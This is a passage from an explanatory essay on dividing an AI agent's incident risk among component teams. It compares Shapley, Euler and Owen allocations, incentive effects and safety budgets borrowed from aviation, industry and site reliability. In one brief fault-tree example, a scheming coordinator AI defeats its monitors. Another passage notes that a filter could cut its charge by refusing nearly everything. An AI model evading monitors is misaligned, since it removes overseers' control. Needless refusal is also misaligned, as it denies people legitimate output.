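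| Method | Diversifying: full allocation | Diversifying: core | Conjunctive: full allocation | Conjunctive: reverse condition | Equal treatment | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaled marginal contributions | Yes* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SCRB | Yes* | No | Yes* | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional to standalone risk | Yes | No | Yes* | No | Yes | No |
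| Euler | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shapley | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aumann-Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nucleolus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*Unless the formula requires dividing by zero.

The Shapley value has every property in the table except one, because its allocations can fall outside the core. The nucleolus lacks only strong monotonicity, which it does not guarantee, but it is also hard to explain to a team and gives no guidance on growth. Balog instead recommends choosing by purpose: the Shapley value for measuring performance, marginal contributions for opening or closing a business, and Euler allocation for pricing.

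Many companies will have both kinds of interaction, with failures compounding within each deployment and losses diversifying across deployments. Such a company could split the cost of each incident equally among the components that had to fail, as the Shapley value does, and then average each component's costs over the company's worst years, as Euler allocation does for expected shortfall. The shares would sum to the total because every dollar lost in those years would be assigned to a component.

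## How each method changes what the component teams do

Once a company charges teams for their shares of the risk, each team has a reason to lower its own share, which is not quite the same as lowering the total. An easy way to measure the difference is to compare how much a team's charge and the total risk each fall when that team cuts its failure rate slightly and the other teams change nothing.

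In the agent example, total risk falls at the rates found earlier: 60 incidents for the planner, 30 for the permission layer and 50 for the filter. The table compares these true rates with the rates at which each team's own charge falls.

| | Planner | Permission layer | Filter | Total charged today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True saving rate | 60 | 30 | 50 | |
| Marginal contributions or Euler, unscaled | 60 | 30 | 50 | 140 |
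| Shapley or Aumann-Shapley | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| SCRB | 29.2 | 10.5 | 19.2 | 60 |
| Rescaled marginal contributions | 25.7 | 11.0 | 19.4 | 60 |

With unscaled charges, a team is credited with its whole saving, but the charges add up to 140 when the total should be 60. The charges under the other methods add up to 60, but a team is credited with only a third to a half of what it saves.

The Shapley value splits each incident equally among the components whose failures were required for it. A team that prevents an incident requiring three failures therefore lowers its own share by only a third of an incident, and the other two teams' shares fall by the same amount. Strong monotonicity guarantees that a team's share does not rise when it adds less risk, but it does not determine how far the share falls. If the filter team halves its misses, the agent has 25 fewer incidents. The filter's Shapley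 share falls by 10, the planner's by 10 and the permission layer's by 5.

Suppose each incident costs the company $10,000, and the filter team would have to spend $150,000 to halve its misses for the next million tasks. The company would save $250,000, so the work is worth doing. But the filter team's charge would fall by only $100,000, leaving the team $50,000 worse off. The same problem arises if the work costs anything between $100,000 and $250,000. The planner and permission teams would gain $150,000 between them and could offer to pay part of the cost. Three teams in one building might arrange that, but it is much less likely with ten components and several companies.

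### Deployments see too much of the saving

The error is in the opposite direction in the deployment example. Growing deployment A raises the company's risk at a rate of 1.8, and shrinking it lowers the risk at the same rate. The table shows how fast each deployment's charge rises as A grows.

| Method | A's charge | B's charge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.60 |
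| Proportional to standalone risk | 2.00 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| Shapley and SCRB | 2.40 | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Euler, recomputed | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |
| Rescaled marginal contributions | 3.27 | −1.47 | 1.80 |

When A grows, every method that collects the full total raises A's charge by more than the growth adds to the company's total, because B's charge falls at the same time. Surprisingly, Euler allocation produces one of the largest overstatements, even though it is the only method that gives correct growth signals.

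A team's Euler allocation is its size multiplied by a rate. A's rate per unit of size is $9u_A/R$, or 1.8 today. If A grows by 1%, its allocation rises by 0.018 at the current rate, which is what the growth adds to the company's risk. But the rate also rises, because a larger A plays a bigger part in the company's bad years. The higher rate moves another 0.0115 from B's allocation to A's. This transfer adds nothing to the company's risk, but it still counts against A's manager.

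Suppose each $1 million of total risk costs the company $100,000 a year, and A earns $250,000 a year before this cost. Growing A by 10% would earn another $25,000 and add about $18,600 to the company's cost of risk, so the company would gain about $6,400. If the company then recomputes the Euler bills, A's rises by $30,000 and B's falls by about $11,500. A's manager would therefore lose $5,000 from growth that benefits the company. If the company instead fixes a price of 1.8 at the start of the year, A's bill rises by only $18,000 and the manager goes ahead.

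The proof that Euler shares give the right signals concerns slopes, the rates at which total risk changes as each business grows or shrinks from its current size. Kromer and Overbeck extend it to risk measures that have no single slope, for example when two scenarios are equally bad. Any of the possible slopes then passes a weaker test, which is that the company will not gain by slightly cutting a business that looks better than average or slightly expanding one that looks worse.

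Even a fixed Euler price can mislead if risk costs more in some businesses than in others. *Euler Allocation for Performance Measurement* (Sen, 2022) gives the example of an insurer with two lines, each with 50 of allocated capital. Line 1 returns 6% on its capital, and investors require 6%. Line 2 returns 8%, and investors require 7.5%. The company earns 0.25 percentage points more than its investors require. Growing Line 1 by 10% would raise this excess return to about 0.27 points, because more of the company's business would then be in the line with cheaper capital. Yet the company might shrink Line 1, because that line earns no excess return itself. An AI company could make the same mistake if it used one price per unit of risk for a medical deployment and a shopping assistant.

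### Why no full allocation gives every team the whole saving

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works. If they divide all of their output among themselves, some will work too little. Likewise, if each team's charge for risk depends only on the total harm, and the charges always sum to that total, no way of setting the charges can make every team choose the effort that is best for the company.

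A short argument proves this when the charges have slopes. Each team's charge must rise by a full dollar for each extra dollar of harm, so all the slopes must be 1. But full allocation requires the slopes to sum to 1, which is impossible with more than one team. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this is not yet a proof, because a company could use charges that jump at a threshold. The full proof covers those as well:

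1. Suppose $n$ teams are all making the effort that is best for the company, with a total harm of $R$ dollars. A team could ease off just enough to add a small harm $\varepsilon$. It would save about $\varepsilon$ in effort, because otherwise a little more or a little less effort would have been better for the company.
2. To deter the team, the extra harm must raise its charge $s_i$ by at least what it would save: $s_i(R+\varepsilon) - s_i(R) \ge \varepsilon$, apart from an error much smaller than $\varepsilon$.
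3. The total does not reveal which team eased off, so the same rise in harm must deter all of them. Together, the charges must rise by about $n\varepsilon$.
4. Under full allocation, they rise by only $\varepsilon$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, this is a contradiction if $n$ is 2 or more.

An AI company usually knows more than the total. Its incident log may record which components failed, and Shapley charges use that information. This does not rescue full allocation in the agent example. If a team's charge is to reflect the whole saving at every combination of failure rates, it must equal the total minus an amount that the team cannot influence. Call these amounts $h_P$, $h_T$ and $h_F$. The three charges then sum to the total only if

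$$2R = h_P + h_T + h_F.$$

Each amount on the right leaves out one team's failure rate, so the right side can't contain the product of all three rates, which appears on the left in the term $60\,x_P x_T x_F$.

If no incident required all three failures, a solution would exist. It would charge the planner and filter teams the whole total each and credit the permission team with the same amount. The charges would add up to the total, but every incident would increase the permission team's credit.

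### Full charges with a fixed refund

Holmström's answer was to drop the requirement that the charges add up to the total. An owner outside the team can then collect more or less than the total, which he saw as an advantage of ordinary firms over partnerships. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the simplest version, in which an employer in effect rents the business to a single worker for a fixed sum. The worker keeps every extra dollar, so one who doesn't mind risk has a full incentive to earn more.

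The same idea works for the agent. The company charges each team its full marginal contribution and gives it a fixed refund. The company can set the refunds so that today's net bills equal the Shapley shares.

| | Planner | Permission layer | Filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 60 | 30 | 50 | 140 |
| Fixed refund | 30 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Net bill today | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Net bill if the filter halves its misses | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

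When the filter halves its misses, its bill now falls by the full 25, so its team would approve the $150,000 project. But the other two bills also fall, by 25 and 15, although those teams did nothing. The three bills then total −5 while the agent still causes 35 incidents, so a central account has to cover the difference of 40.

A company that can measure each team's failure rate can do better by setting fixed prices. It charges the filter 50 times its failure rate, the planner 60 times and the permission layer 30 times, and gives the same refunds. If the filter halves its misses, only its own bill changes, and the bills sum to 35, the new total. The prices go out of date when several teams improve together. If all three halve their failure rates, the bills sum to −10, but the company has 13.75 incidents to cover. It still needs the central account, but the gap is much smaller.

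The refund works only if a team cannot influence it. Suppose the company resets the refunds every year so that net bills match the latest Shapley shares. After halving its misses, the filter team saves 25 in the first year but only 10 in each later year, as it would under plain Shapley charges. A team that expects this will give up most of the projects that the refund was meant to make worthwhile.

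Full charges also expose teams to more luck. If incidents happen independently, the number involving the filter, which averages 50 per million tasks, will typically vary by about 7 between batches of that size. The filter's Shapley share varies by only about 3, since it counts each incident as a half or a third. Holmström's lecture treats this trade-off between incentive and risk as the central difficulty in paying people who dislike risk. He advises basing pay on whatever measure is most informative about what the person did. For the filter team, that is probably the filter's miss rate on a large, fixed set of harmful outputs, because the number of incidents depends too much on how often the planner makes mistakes.

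Charging by incident count also gives teams a reason to hide incidents. An incident that required all three failures adds $10,000 to each team's bill, so the three teams together save $30,000 if nobody reports it. They would also be willing to spend up to $30,000 to prevent an incident that costs the company only $10,000.

Border gives a different rule that needs no charges. Every member gets a bonus, but only if the total meets a target, and the bonus has to be worth more to each member than the effort it takes. This works in a model without chance, but an agent that averages 60 incidents will miss a target of 60 nearly half the time, even if every team does its job. A team also has no reason to try if it expects another team to push the total over the target.

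Holmström is now wary of strong incentives inside firms in general. He cites Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A filter team charged for every miss could reduce its charge to almost nothing by blocking nearly everything the planner writes. The company would need a separate measure to catch useless refusals, especially when the charge is strong, because the total risk counts only harmful incidents.

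### Splitting a safeguard raises its bill

Shapley charges also depend on how many components make up a safeguard. Suppose the company divides the filter into two layers, each with its own team, and an output has to get past both. If the two layers together miss as many harmful outputs as the single filter did, the total stays at 60, and $x_F$ becomes the product of two failure rates, $x_1 x_2$. The Shapley method now splits the 20 incidents that involved the planner and the filter three ways, and the 30 that also involved the permission layer four ways.

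| | Planner | Permission layer | Filter layers together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Two layers | 24.2 | 7.5 | 28.3 | 60 |
| Three layers | 21 | 6 | 33 | 60 |

The filter group's allocated risk rises by more than 40% when the group splits in two, although the agent is as safe as before. The planner team is allocated less risk without having done anything to reduce it. Rescaled marginal contributions are worse, raising the filter group's allocation from 21.4 to 31.6.

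This discourages layered defence. If the filter team adds a second layer with its own owner, the two layers together must miss at least 29% fewer harmful outputs than the first did alone before the group's allocated risk falls. A second layer that cut misses by 20% would prevent 10 incidents but raise the group's allocated risk from 20 to 22.7. A very good second layer would still lower it, but safety engineers often add modest ones.

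The Aumann-Shapley value gives the same result whether one team owns the layers or two teams do. But if the formula tracks the layers' failures separately, the group's share is 28.3 in both cases, so two layers still get a larger share than one.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, solves the problem by treating the two filter layers as a group. It averages over only those orders of arrival in which a group's members arrive consecutively. With four components there are 24 orders, and the filter layers are adjacent in 12 of them. The group then gets 20, the share that a single filter would get, and each filter layer gets 10. The planner and the permission layer return to 30 and 10.

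The company still has to decide which components form a group, and teams will favour groupings that lower their own shares. If the permission-layer and filter teams persuaded the company to treat their components as one group of safeguards, those components' shares would fall from 10 and 20 to 7.5 and 17.5, and the planner's would rise from 30 to 35. The company should therefore group components in advance by what they do, and not regroup them whenever it reorganises its managers.

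### A better first filter can weaken the second

Suppose the company keeps the two layers and uses ordinary Shapley charges. Each layer misses about 32% of the harmful outputs that reach it, so 10% get past both. The second team has to spend $80,000 per million tasks on upkeep, or its miss rate will double.

At first, the second team has good reason to pay for upkeep, because without it the agent would have 50 more incidents and the team's charge would rise by about $142,000. Then the first team cuts its misses by 80%, so neglecting the second layer would cause only 10 more incidents. Those incidents would still do $100,000 of harm, so the company wants the upkeep to continue. But the second team stops the upkeep, because its charge would rise by only about $28,000.

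The agent looks safe as long as the first filter works. If that filter goes down, incidents rise to 326 per million tasks, compared with 168 if the second team had maintained its layer. Full marginal charges would have led the second team to maintain it, because dropping the layer would have raised the team's bill by $100,000. Those charges would not be enough if upkeep cost $120,000, unless the total risk included the chance of an outage. A risk formula that leaves out outages undervalues backups under any allocation method.

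### Teams that estimate their own risk

So far we have assumed that the company knows every failure rate. In practice, the filter team probably measures its own filter. Suppose the team reports 20% fewer misses than the filter actually has.

| | Planner | Permission layer | Filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Shapley shares | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Filter reports 20% fewer misses | 26 | 8 | 16 | 50 |
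| Same report, scaled to 60 counted incidents | 31.2 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 60 |

If the company calculates the total from the teams' reports, ten incidents go uncounted and all three teams' allocations fall, so no team has a reason to object. If the company counts real incidents and scales the allocations to match, the filter team gains only 0.8 instead of 4, and the planner team has a reason to check the filter's figures.

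Under Euler allocation, deployment teams check each other better. If A reports a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 3, its Euler share falls from 1.8 to 1.23, but B's rises from 3.2 to 3.43, and B's manager will want to know why.

Holmström saw the problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company had built a large planning model for dividing investment among its 20 to 30 factories, and it sent him to collect the data. The factories' staff wanted to know which numbers would get their factory the money it needed. He came to doubt the data, partly because he suspected gaming, and recommended abandoning the project. He had more success with small models that helped each factory with its own planning, and he explained why those models gave the answers they did.

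The company can also design charges to encourage honest reports. *On the Allocation of Fixed and Variable Costs from Service Departments* considers a service department that chooses its mix of fixed and variable costs using other departments' forecasts, then meets their demand. It examines three ways of allocating those costs to encourage accurate forecasts and efficient use of the service. One is a Groves scheme, which uses the same principle as the fixed refund. If a team's bill equals the measured total harm minus an amount it can't influence, the team gains nothing directly from a false estimate, which can only lead the company to make worse decisions that raise the total and therefore the team's bill. The company must measure the harm itself, which is difficult when harm is rare.

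### Evidence from factories, insurers and banks

The evidence on how organisations respond to such charges comes from other industries, so applying it to AI teams involves some guesswork.

In 1979, Jerold Zimmerman suggested two reasons why firms allocate overheads to managers who cannot control them. The allocation works like a tax that leaves managers less to spend on perks, and it can stand in for costs that are hard to observe, such as the delays one department causes for others by using a shared service. *Cost Allocation Revisited* supports his argument with a model of a computer system that slows down when too many people use it. But *Variable Cost Allocation in a Principal/Agent Model* (Magee, 1988) shows that charging people more for using more of a resource may motivate them badly, and that it can even be best to pay them more for using it. If an AI company charged teams for each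 case they sent to human reviewers, it might save the reviewers' time, or it might discourage the referrals it wanted. These arguments are theoretical and do not establish which effect is larger in practice.

Insurers provide more direct evidence. Guan and colleagues report that insurers are reluctant to use Euler allocations, citing respondents in a 2019 study by Laure Cabantous and Andreas Tsanakas.

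In an earlier paper, *The Model Ajar* (2018), Tsanakas and Cabantous interviewed 31 people who worked with capital models in the London insurance market. Underwriters, who decide which risks to insure, often disputed the model's assumptions about their own line of business. One senior actuary said they always would when the results affected their plans. At one firm, the modellers and underwriters reached a compromise. At another, the model's results supported buying less reinsurance, but an underwriter refused because the reinsurer had helped him through a bad time.

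None of this proves that anyone was dishonest. Underwriters know things about their business that modellers don't, and some of their objections probably improved the model. But the inputs had become partly negotiated, and an AI company should expect the same once its failure rates affect budgets.

Bank regulators have considered charging banks for the harm they do to others. Liu and Staum (2010), in *Systemic Risk Components and Deposit Insurance Premia*, discuss a bank that lends to another and fails when the borrower defaults. The borrower made bad investments, but the lender chose to lend to it. If each bank pays only for losses to its own depositors, the lender pays for the borrower's mistakes. If the borrower pays for the harm it causes elsewhere, its premium rises whenever its lenders become weaker, even if it has not changed. The filter team has the same complaint when its share of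 the risk rises because the planner got worse. Liu and Staum had no attractive solution. Staum (2012), in *Systemic risk components and deposit insurance premia*, argues that methods designed for portfolios have limited use for financial systems, which have a richer structure.

One of Liu and Staum's models shows what a company gives up if it refuses to pay credits. When banks fail, the surviving banks can buy the failed banks' assets at full value, up to the value of the assets they already hold, and outsiders buy the rest at a discount. Suppose failed banks hold $60 billion of assets, survivors hold $40 billion and outsiders pay 20% below full value. Outsiders buy the remaining $20 billion, so the deposit insurer loses an extra $4 billion.

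The insurer could charge failed banks 20% of their assets and credit survivors with 20% of theirs, which comes to $12 billion in charges minus $8 billion in credits. A surviving bank with $10 billion of assets would then get a credit of $2 billion, but would pay $2 billion if it failed. This $4 billion difference is exactly what its failure would add to the insurer's loss. Without credits, the same bank would go from paying nothing to paying about $1.1 billion, less than a third of the harm. Liu and Staum note that negative premiums would be awkward in practice. A company may find it equally awkward to credit its filter team for incidents that never happened, but without such credits the team's charge will reflect less of the harm it prevents.

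## Turning shares into limits for each team

Suppose the company decides that 60 incidents per million tasks are too many and sets the agent's risk budget at 30. An obvious first step is to halve every Shapley share, which gives the planner 15 incidents, the permission layer 5 and the filter 10. These figures add up to the budget, but no team can check its own. The planner's Shapley share is

$$10\,x_P + 10\,x_P x_F + 10\,x_P x_T x_F,$$

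so the failure rate that keeps it at 15 depends on the other two teams:

| The other two components | Planner failure rate that gives a share of 15 |
|---|---|
| Both as today | 0.50 |
| Permission layer at 2/3 and filter at 1/2 of today's rates | 0.82 |
| Permission layer as today, filter misses twice as much | 0.30 |

A planner team could halve its failures and still exceed its share of 15 because the filter got worse, so that share cannot serve as the team's limit.

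### From a share to a failure rate

Converting a share into a failure rate requires an assumption about the other components. The simplest is that they stay as they are today. Each team's share is then proportional to its own failure rate, so each team has to halve its rate. But if all three teams do so, the total falls to 13.75, less than half the budget, because each limit was calculated as if the other teams would change nothing. The company then pays for far more improvement than it wanted.

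The company could instead look for rates that give all three target shares at once. The only such rates are 0.5 for the planner and 1 for each safeguard. The planner's share exceeds the filter's by the planner's solo incidents, $10\,x_P$. Their targets differ by 5, so $x_P$ must be 0.5. The safeguards then meet their targets without any change, so halving every share requires work only from the planner team.

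A simpler method is to choose the teams' maximum failure rates directly, so that the formula gives a total of 30 or less. Because the total never falls when a failure rate rises, it stays within the budget if every team stays within its limit. No team needs to know how the others are doing, and the only assumption about them is now that they meet their own limits. Many sets of limits keep the total within the budget, and the company can choose among them by cost.

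### The cheapest way to reach 30

Suppose that cutting a component's failure rate to $x$ times today's rate costs $k \times (-\ln x)$ million dollars, where $k$ is 3 for the planner, 1 for the permission layer and 2 for the filter. Each halving of the rate then costs about $0.69k$ million dollars, and no finite budget can bring the rate to zero.

| Plan | Planner | Permission layer | Filter | Total risk | Cost ($ million) |
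|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every team halves its rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.75 | 4.16 |
| Only the planner improves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 2.08 |
| Equal cuts | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 30 | 1.85 |
| Cheapest plan | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 30 | 1.79 |

To find the cheapest plan, consider a 1% cut in one component's failure rate. It costs about $0.01k_i$ and prevents about $0.01g_i$ incidents, where

$$g_i = x_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

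is the component's gradient contribution, the same quantity as its Euler share. The ratio $g_i/k_i$ is therefore the number of incidents prevented per million dollars. If one team's ratio were higher than another's, the company could save money by moving a little of the work to the first team. In the cheapest plan, the ratios must be equal for all teams that make cuts, and no idle team can have a higher one.

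The same rule follows from calculus. Minimising the cost subject to $R = 30$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

$$-\frac{k_i}{x_i} + \lambda \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_i = \frac{k_i}{\lambda}.$$

The gradient contributions are proportional to $k$. Any plan that satisfies the rule has the lowest cost overall, because the total risk is convex in the logarithms of the failure rates and the cost is linear in them.

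Today the ratios are 60/3 = 20 for the planner, 30/1 = 30 for the permission layer and 50/2 = 25 for the filter. The permission layer has the highest ratio, so the first dollar should go there, even though its Shapley share is the smallest. Under the cheapest plan, the gradient contributions are 30, 10 and 20, so every ratio is 10.

The planner has the largest Shapley share today, but its team makes no changes. After the other two teams have finished their repairs, the planner's share is 18.3 of the remaining 30 incidents. The cost of repairs affects which team should make them, but not how much of the risk is attributed to each team. The company could still ask the planner team to help pay for the work.

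The cheapest plan is sensitive to the cost estimates. If $k$ were 2 for the planner instead of 3, the cheapest plan would be to halve the planner's failures and leave the safeguards as they were, at a cost of 1.39. The original plan would cost 1.79, which is 29% above the minimum. Equal cuts would cost 1.54, or 11% above the minimum, compared with only 3% under the original estimates. Equal cuts are a sensible choice for a company that doesn't know what improvements cost.

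The last step is to write the limits in units that each team can measure. The filter misses 10% of harmful outputs today, and its limit under the cheapest plan is 5%. The permission layer may allow at most 6.7% of destructive commands, down from 10%. The planner must not get worse, which for destructive commands means issuing at most 3,000 per million tasks.

These limits are much easier to test than shares. Estimating a share took millions of runs, but the filter team can test its limit by running the filter on 1,000 known harmful outputs. If the filter misses 38 or fewer, the team can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. The test outputs have to resemble what the planner writes, and they should include commands that the permission layer has wrongly allowed, since both safeguards may fail for the same reason.

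### Targets that add up

Engineers in several industries already divide a failure target among parts. They add the parts' allowances when any one failure is enough to cause the harm, and multiply them when the harm requires several failures.

Teams that run online services mostly set limits that add up to the total. Google gives a service an error budget, which is the amount of failure its target allows. A service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for 53 minutes a year. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) divides those 53 minutes for a service that relies on five others, any of which can bring it down. Each of the five gets 0.001% of the year, or about 5 minutes. Together they get about 26 minutes, which leaves the other half of the budget for the service's own faults.

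They then turn the 27 minutes into a requirement for the people on call. They expect the service to have one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of it. Together these are equivalent to 1.6 full outages, so the team has about 17 minutes to end each outage. Monitoring gets 2 minutes to raise the alarm, an engineer gets 5 to start work, and 10 remain for the fix. Everyone involved can measure their own part, which a planner team with a share of 15 incidents cannot do.

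Process plants use a similar sum. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure measures for safety functions and allocates each target to the system performing the function. The strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, according to *Nuclear Safety*, a page in Gooen's framework for delegating tasks to AI. If a function needs a sensor, a logic unit and an actuator, their failure probabilities must sum to no more than the function's target.

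Adding the parts' separate chances of failure is safe even if the failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one part fails never exceeds their sum. The filter team could divide its own limit this way. If harmful output gets through whenever the detector misses it or the routing software fails to send it to the detector, the team could allow 4% for detector misses and 1% for routing failures.

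Some of the allowance has to cover unnoticed failures. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, points out that the chance of a hidden fault in a safety system grows until someone finds and repairs it. Suppose the filter's routing silently breaks once in 1,000 days on average. If the team checks it every 20 days, it will be broken about 1% of the time, which uses up the whole routing allowance. Checking it daily reduces that to about 0.05%. A limit on a safeguard should therefore specify how often the team tests it.

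### Targets that multiply

Aviation uses both rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the origin of the agency's best-known number, one in a billion. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a budget of one per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the budget, one per billion flight hours.

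The regulators first divided the budget among kinds of disaster, whose risks add up to the total, and left the division among components until later. For the agent, an equal split would allow 10 incidents of each of the three kinds. The first kind requires only the planner to fail and already accounts for 10 incidents. The second must fall from 20 to 10, so the filter must halve its failure rate. The third must fall from 30 to 10, so even with the filter's failure rate halved, the permission layer must reduce its own to 2/3 of its current level. These limits match those in the cheapest plan only because of the figures chosen for this example, since an equal split uses no information about costs.

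For each kind of disaster, the probabilities of the failures that combine to cause it are multiplied, and the FAA adds two rules so that safety doesn't depend on the product alone. The first is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The second applies when a catastrophe needs two failures and one could stay hidden for more than a flight, and it caps each failure separately. The hidden one may be present with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the other may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If both were at their caps, the product would be ten times the allowed limit, so at least one must be below its cap. In a worked example, a pair with a joint probability of one in a billion per flight fails the second rule because its hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000.

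An AI company has good reason to copy the separate caps. If it limited only the combined misses of the filter and the permission layer, one could get worse while the other made up for it, as happened with the two filter layers. The rule against single failures would also have applied to the PocketOS deletion if there was no second barrier once an agent had a broad token.

Carmakers set the strongest condition on multiplication. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers both splitting safety requirements and analysing dependent failures. An engineer can replace one demanding requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, but only if the parts that implement them are sufficiently independent. If they are not, both requirements keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

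In the agent, the planner issues 3,000 destructive commands per million tasks, and the cheapest plan lets 10 of them cause harm. If the two safeguards fail independently, they can meet this target while missing up to 6.7% and 5% of the commands they check. If the company can't show independence, the carmakers' rule would require each safeguard to meet the full target alone, missing no more than 0.33%, a fifteenth of the filter's 5% limit.

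None of these industries assumes independence by default. The FAA asks for specific studies to confirm it. IEC (2010) provides a method for quantifying only hardware-related common causes of failure. Treynor and colleagues note that three copies of data, each available 99.9% of the time, would in theory all be unavailable for only one in a billion requests, but that the correlation between real copies is never zero.

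### Component budgets for AI

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY framework is an explicit attempt to give each part of an AI system its own risk budget. Datasets, hardware and models each have a maximum risk. If any part exceeds its maximum, the monitoring system has to intervene, for example by restricting the use of a dataset or model.

Banerjee and Raju call the division operational and do not claim that the three sources are causally independent. The calibration procedure absorbs interactions between them. For example, if a model leaks personal records only because they were in its training data, the calibration determines whether that risk counts against the data budget or the model budget. Recalibrating could move the risk from one budget to the other without any change to the system.

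The three maximums are also stricter than a limit on the total. If the model's risk is 1 over its maximum and the dataset's is 5 under, CENTRY requires action even though the system is within budget. This strictness could be reasonable if teams could check their limits separately, but nobody can observe the component risks directly. CENTRY treats the monitored system as a black box and infers the risks from its inputs and actions, so a data team found to be over budget has no measurement of its own to verify or dispute the finding. The paper's guarantees depend on calibrated estimates and on interventions that can reduce the risk. For now, CENTRY's figures seem better suited to triggering an investigation than to setting limits that teams must meet.

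*Nuclear Safety* offers a more traditional design for AI, a fault tree for harmful code reaching production. Its target is less than one event in a million years, or $10^{-6}$ per year. On one path, code review, static analysis, tests and a human approver all fail, with a combined probability of $10^{-7}$. On a second path, a scheming coordinator defeats its monitors, also with a probability of $10^{-7}$. Human error or malice adds $10^{-6}$, bringing the total to $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which exceeds the target.

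The page recommends investing in the human path because it is the largest. The advice is right, but only because eliminating the other two paths would still leave $10^{-6}$, which is not below the target, so the company has to improve the human path whatever it costs. Size alone would not justify the investment, as the example of the agent's planner shows. The estimate for the first path multiplies four probabilities as if the checks were independent, although a well-disguised flaw could get past all four.

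There is much less to report about the companies that build the most capable models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such risk management is still voluntary. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister describes the world's risk management frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". He also points to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds safeguards once a model can do certain things.

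Those commitments set thresholds for adding protection, but they are not risk budgets because they don't state how much harm a company will tolerate or how much each team may contribute. This evidence doesn't identify any laboratory that has published a numerical total and divided it among components, but a general remark about frameworks can't establish that none has.

### A reserve and its owner

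If the teams' limits add up to the whole budget, none of it is left for harms that the formula omits. The FAA recommends extra conservatism where nobody can validate an important assumption, and allows manufacturers to relax it later using data from service.

Suppose the company keeps 5 of its 30 incidents in reserve and sets limits that total 25. The lowest-cost plan leaves the permission layer at 2/3 and the filter at 1/2, but the planner must now come down to 5/6, which raises the cost from 1.79 to 2.34. At a budget of exactly 30, the planner was just about to become worth improving, so the whole reduction from 30 to 25 comes from improving it.

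The reserve covers a moderate error in the independence assumption. Under these limits, the planner issues 2,500 destructive commands per million tasks and the permission layer wrongly allows 167 of them. If the filter misses 5% of those 167, about 8 cause harm. If it misses 8%, about 13 do, which uses up the reserve. In Yang's test of two language-model judges, joint misses were nearly five times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently. An error of that size would add about 30 incidents, so a small reserve cannot replace measuring how the safeguards fail together.

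Much larger margins are expensive. In *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, Gooen mentions uncertainty factors of 100 to 1,000 in pharmacology. Even a factor of ten would mean setting the agent's limits for 3 incidents. The cheapest way to do that costs 8.70 and requires the planner to eliminate 90% of its failures.

The reserve needs an owner with authority over the whole agent, most naturally the person who decides how the components fit together. If no one owns it, each team will tend to treat it as its own spare capacity, and three teams could each plan to use the same 5 incidents. The owner should record every use of the reserve and the date by which the team must be back within its limit.

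### When to recompute

The limits are only as good as the formula behind them, and the formula goes out of date. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, puts the share of outages caused by changes at roughly 70%. In aviation, any modification requires at least an assessment of its effect on the existing safety analysis, which may conclude that the analysis still holds. A company that runs an agent could recompute its limits whenever one of these things happens:

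- A team releases a new version of a component, or the base model behind several components changes.
- The agent gets a new tool or a new kind of user.
- An incident occurs that none of the three terms describes.
- Tests show that the safeguards miss the same cases more often than the formula assumes.
- The agent causes 40 or more incidents in a million tasks. If the true average were 30, chance alone would produce such a count about one time in 20.

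The company should also recompute on a fixed date, since a gradual change in how people use the agent may not trigger any of these. Most recomputations will be quick. If only the filter has changed, its team can measure the new miss rate and put it into the formula. A new base model, however, requires new tests of how often the safeguards fail together.

### What happens on a breach

A team can exceed its limit while the total stays within budget. Suppose the filter's miss rate rises to 6% and the other teams are at their limits. The total is then 28.3, so the filter has used 3.3 of the reserve. The filter team has to repair or roll back its component, but the company doesn't have to stop the agent, and the other teams don't have to change anything.

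The total can also exceed the budget while every team meets its limit. The formula is then wrong, perhaps because the safeguards share a weakness or because nobody had listed some interaction. The owner of the reserve has to act, since blaming a team that met its limit would only make the teams distrust the limits.

Google's rules for error budgets separate these responsibilities. Under *Embracing Risk*, product managers set a service's target, a neutral monitoring system measures it, and new releases can go out while budget remains. Failures in a network or data centre also count against the budget, even though the developers did not cause them. Thurgood's policy halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs once the budget for the past four weeks is used up.

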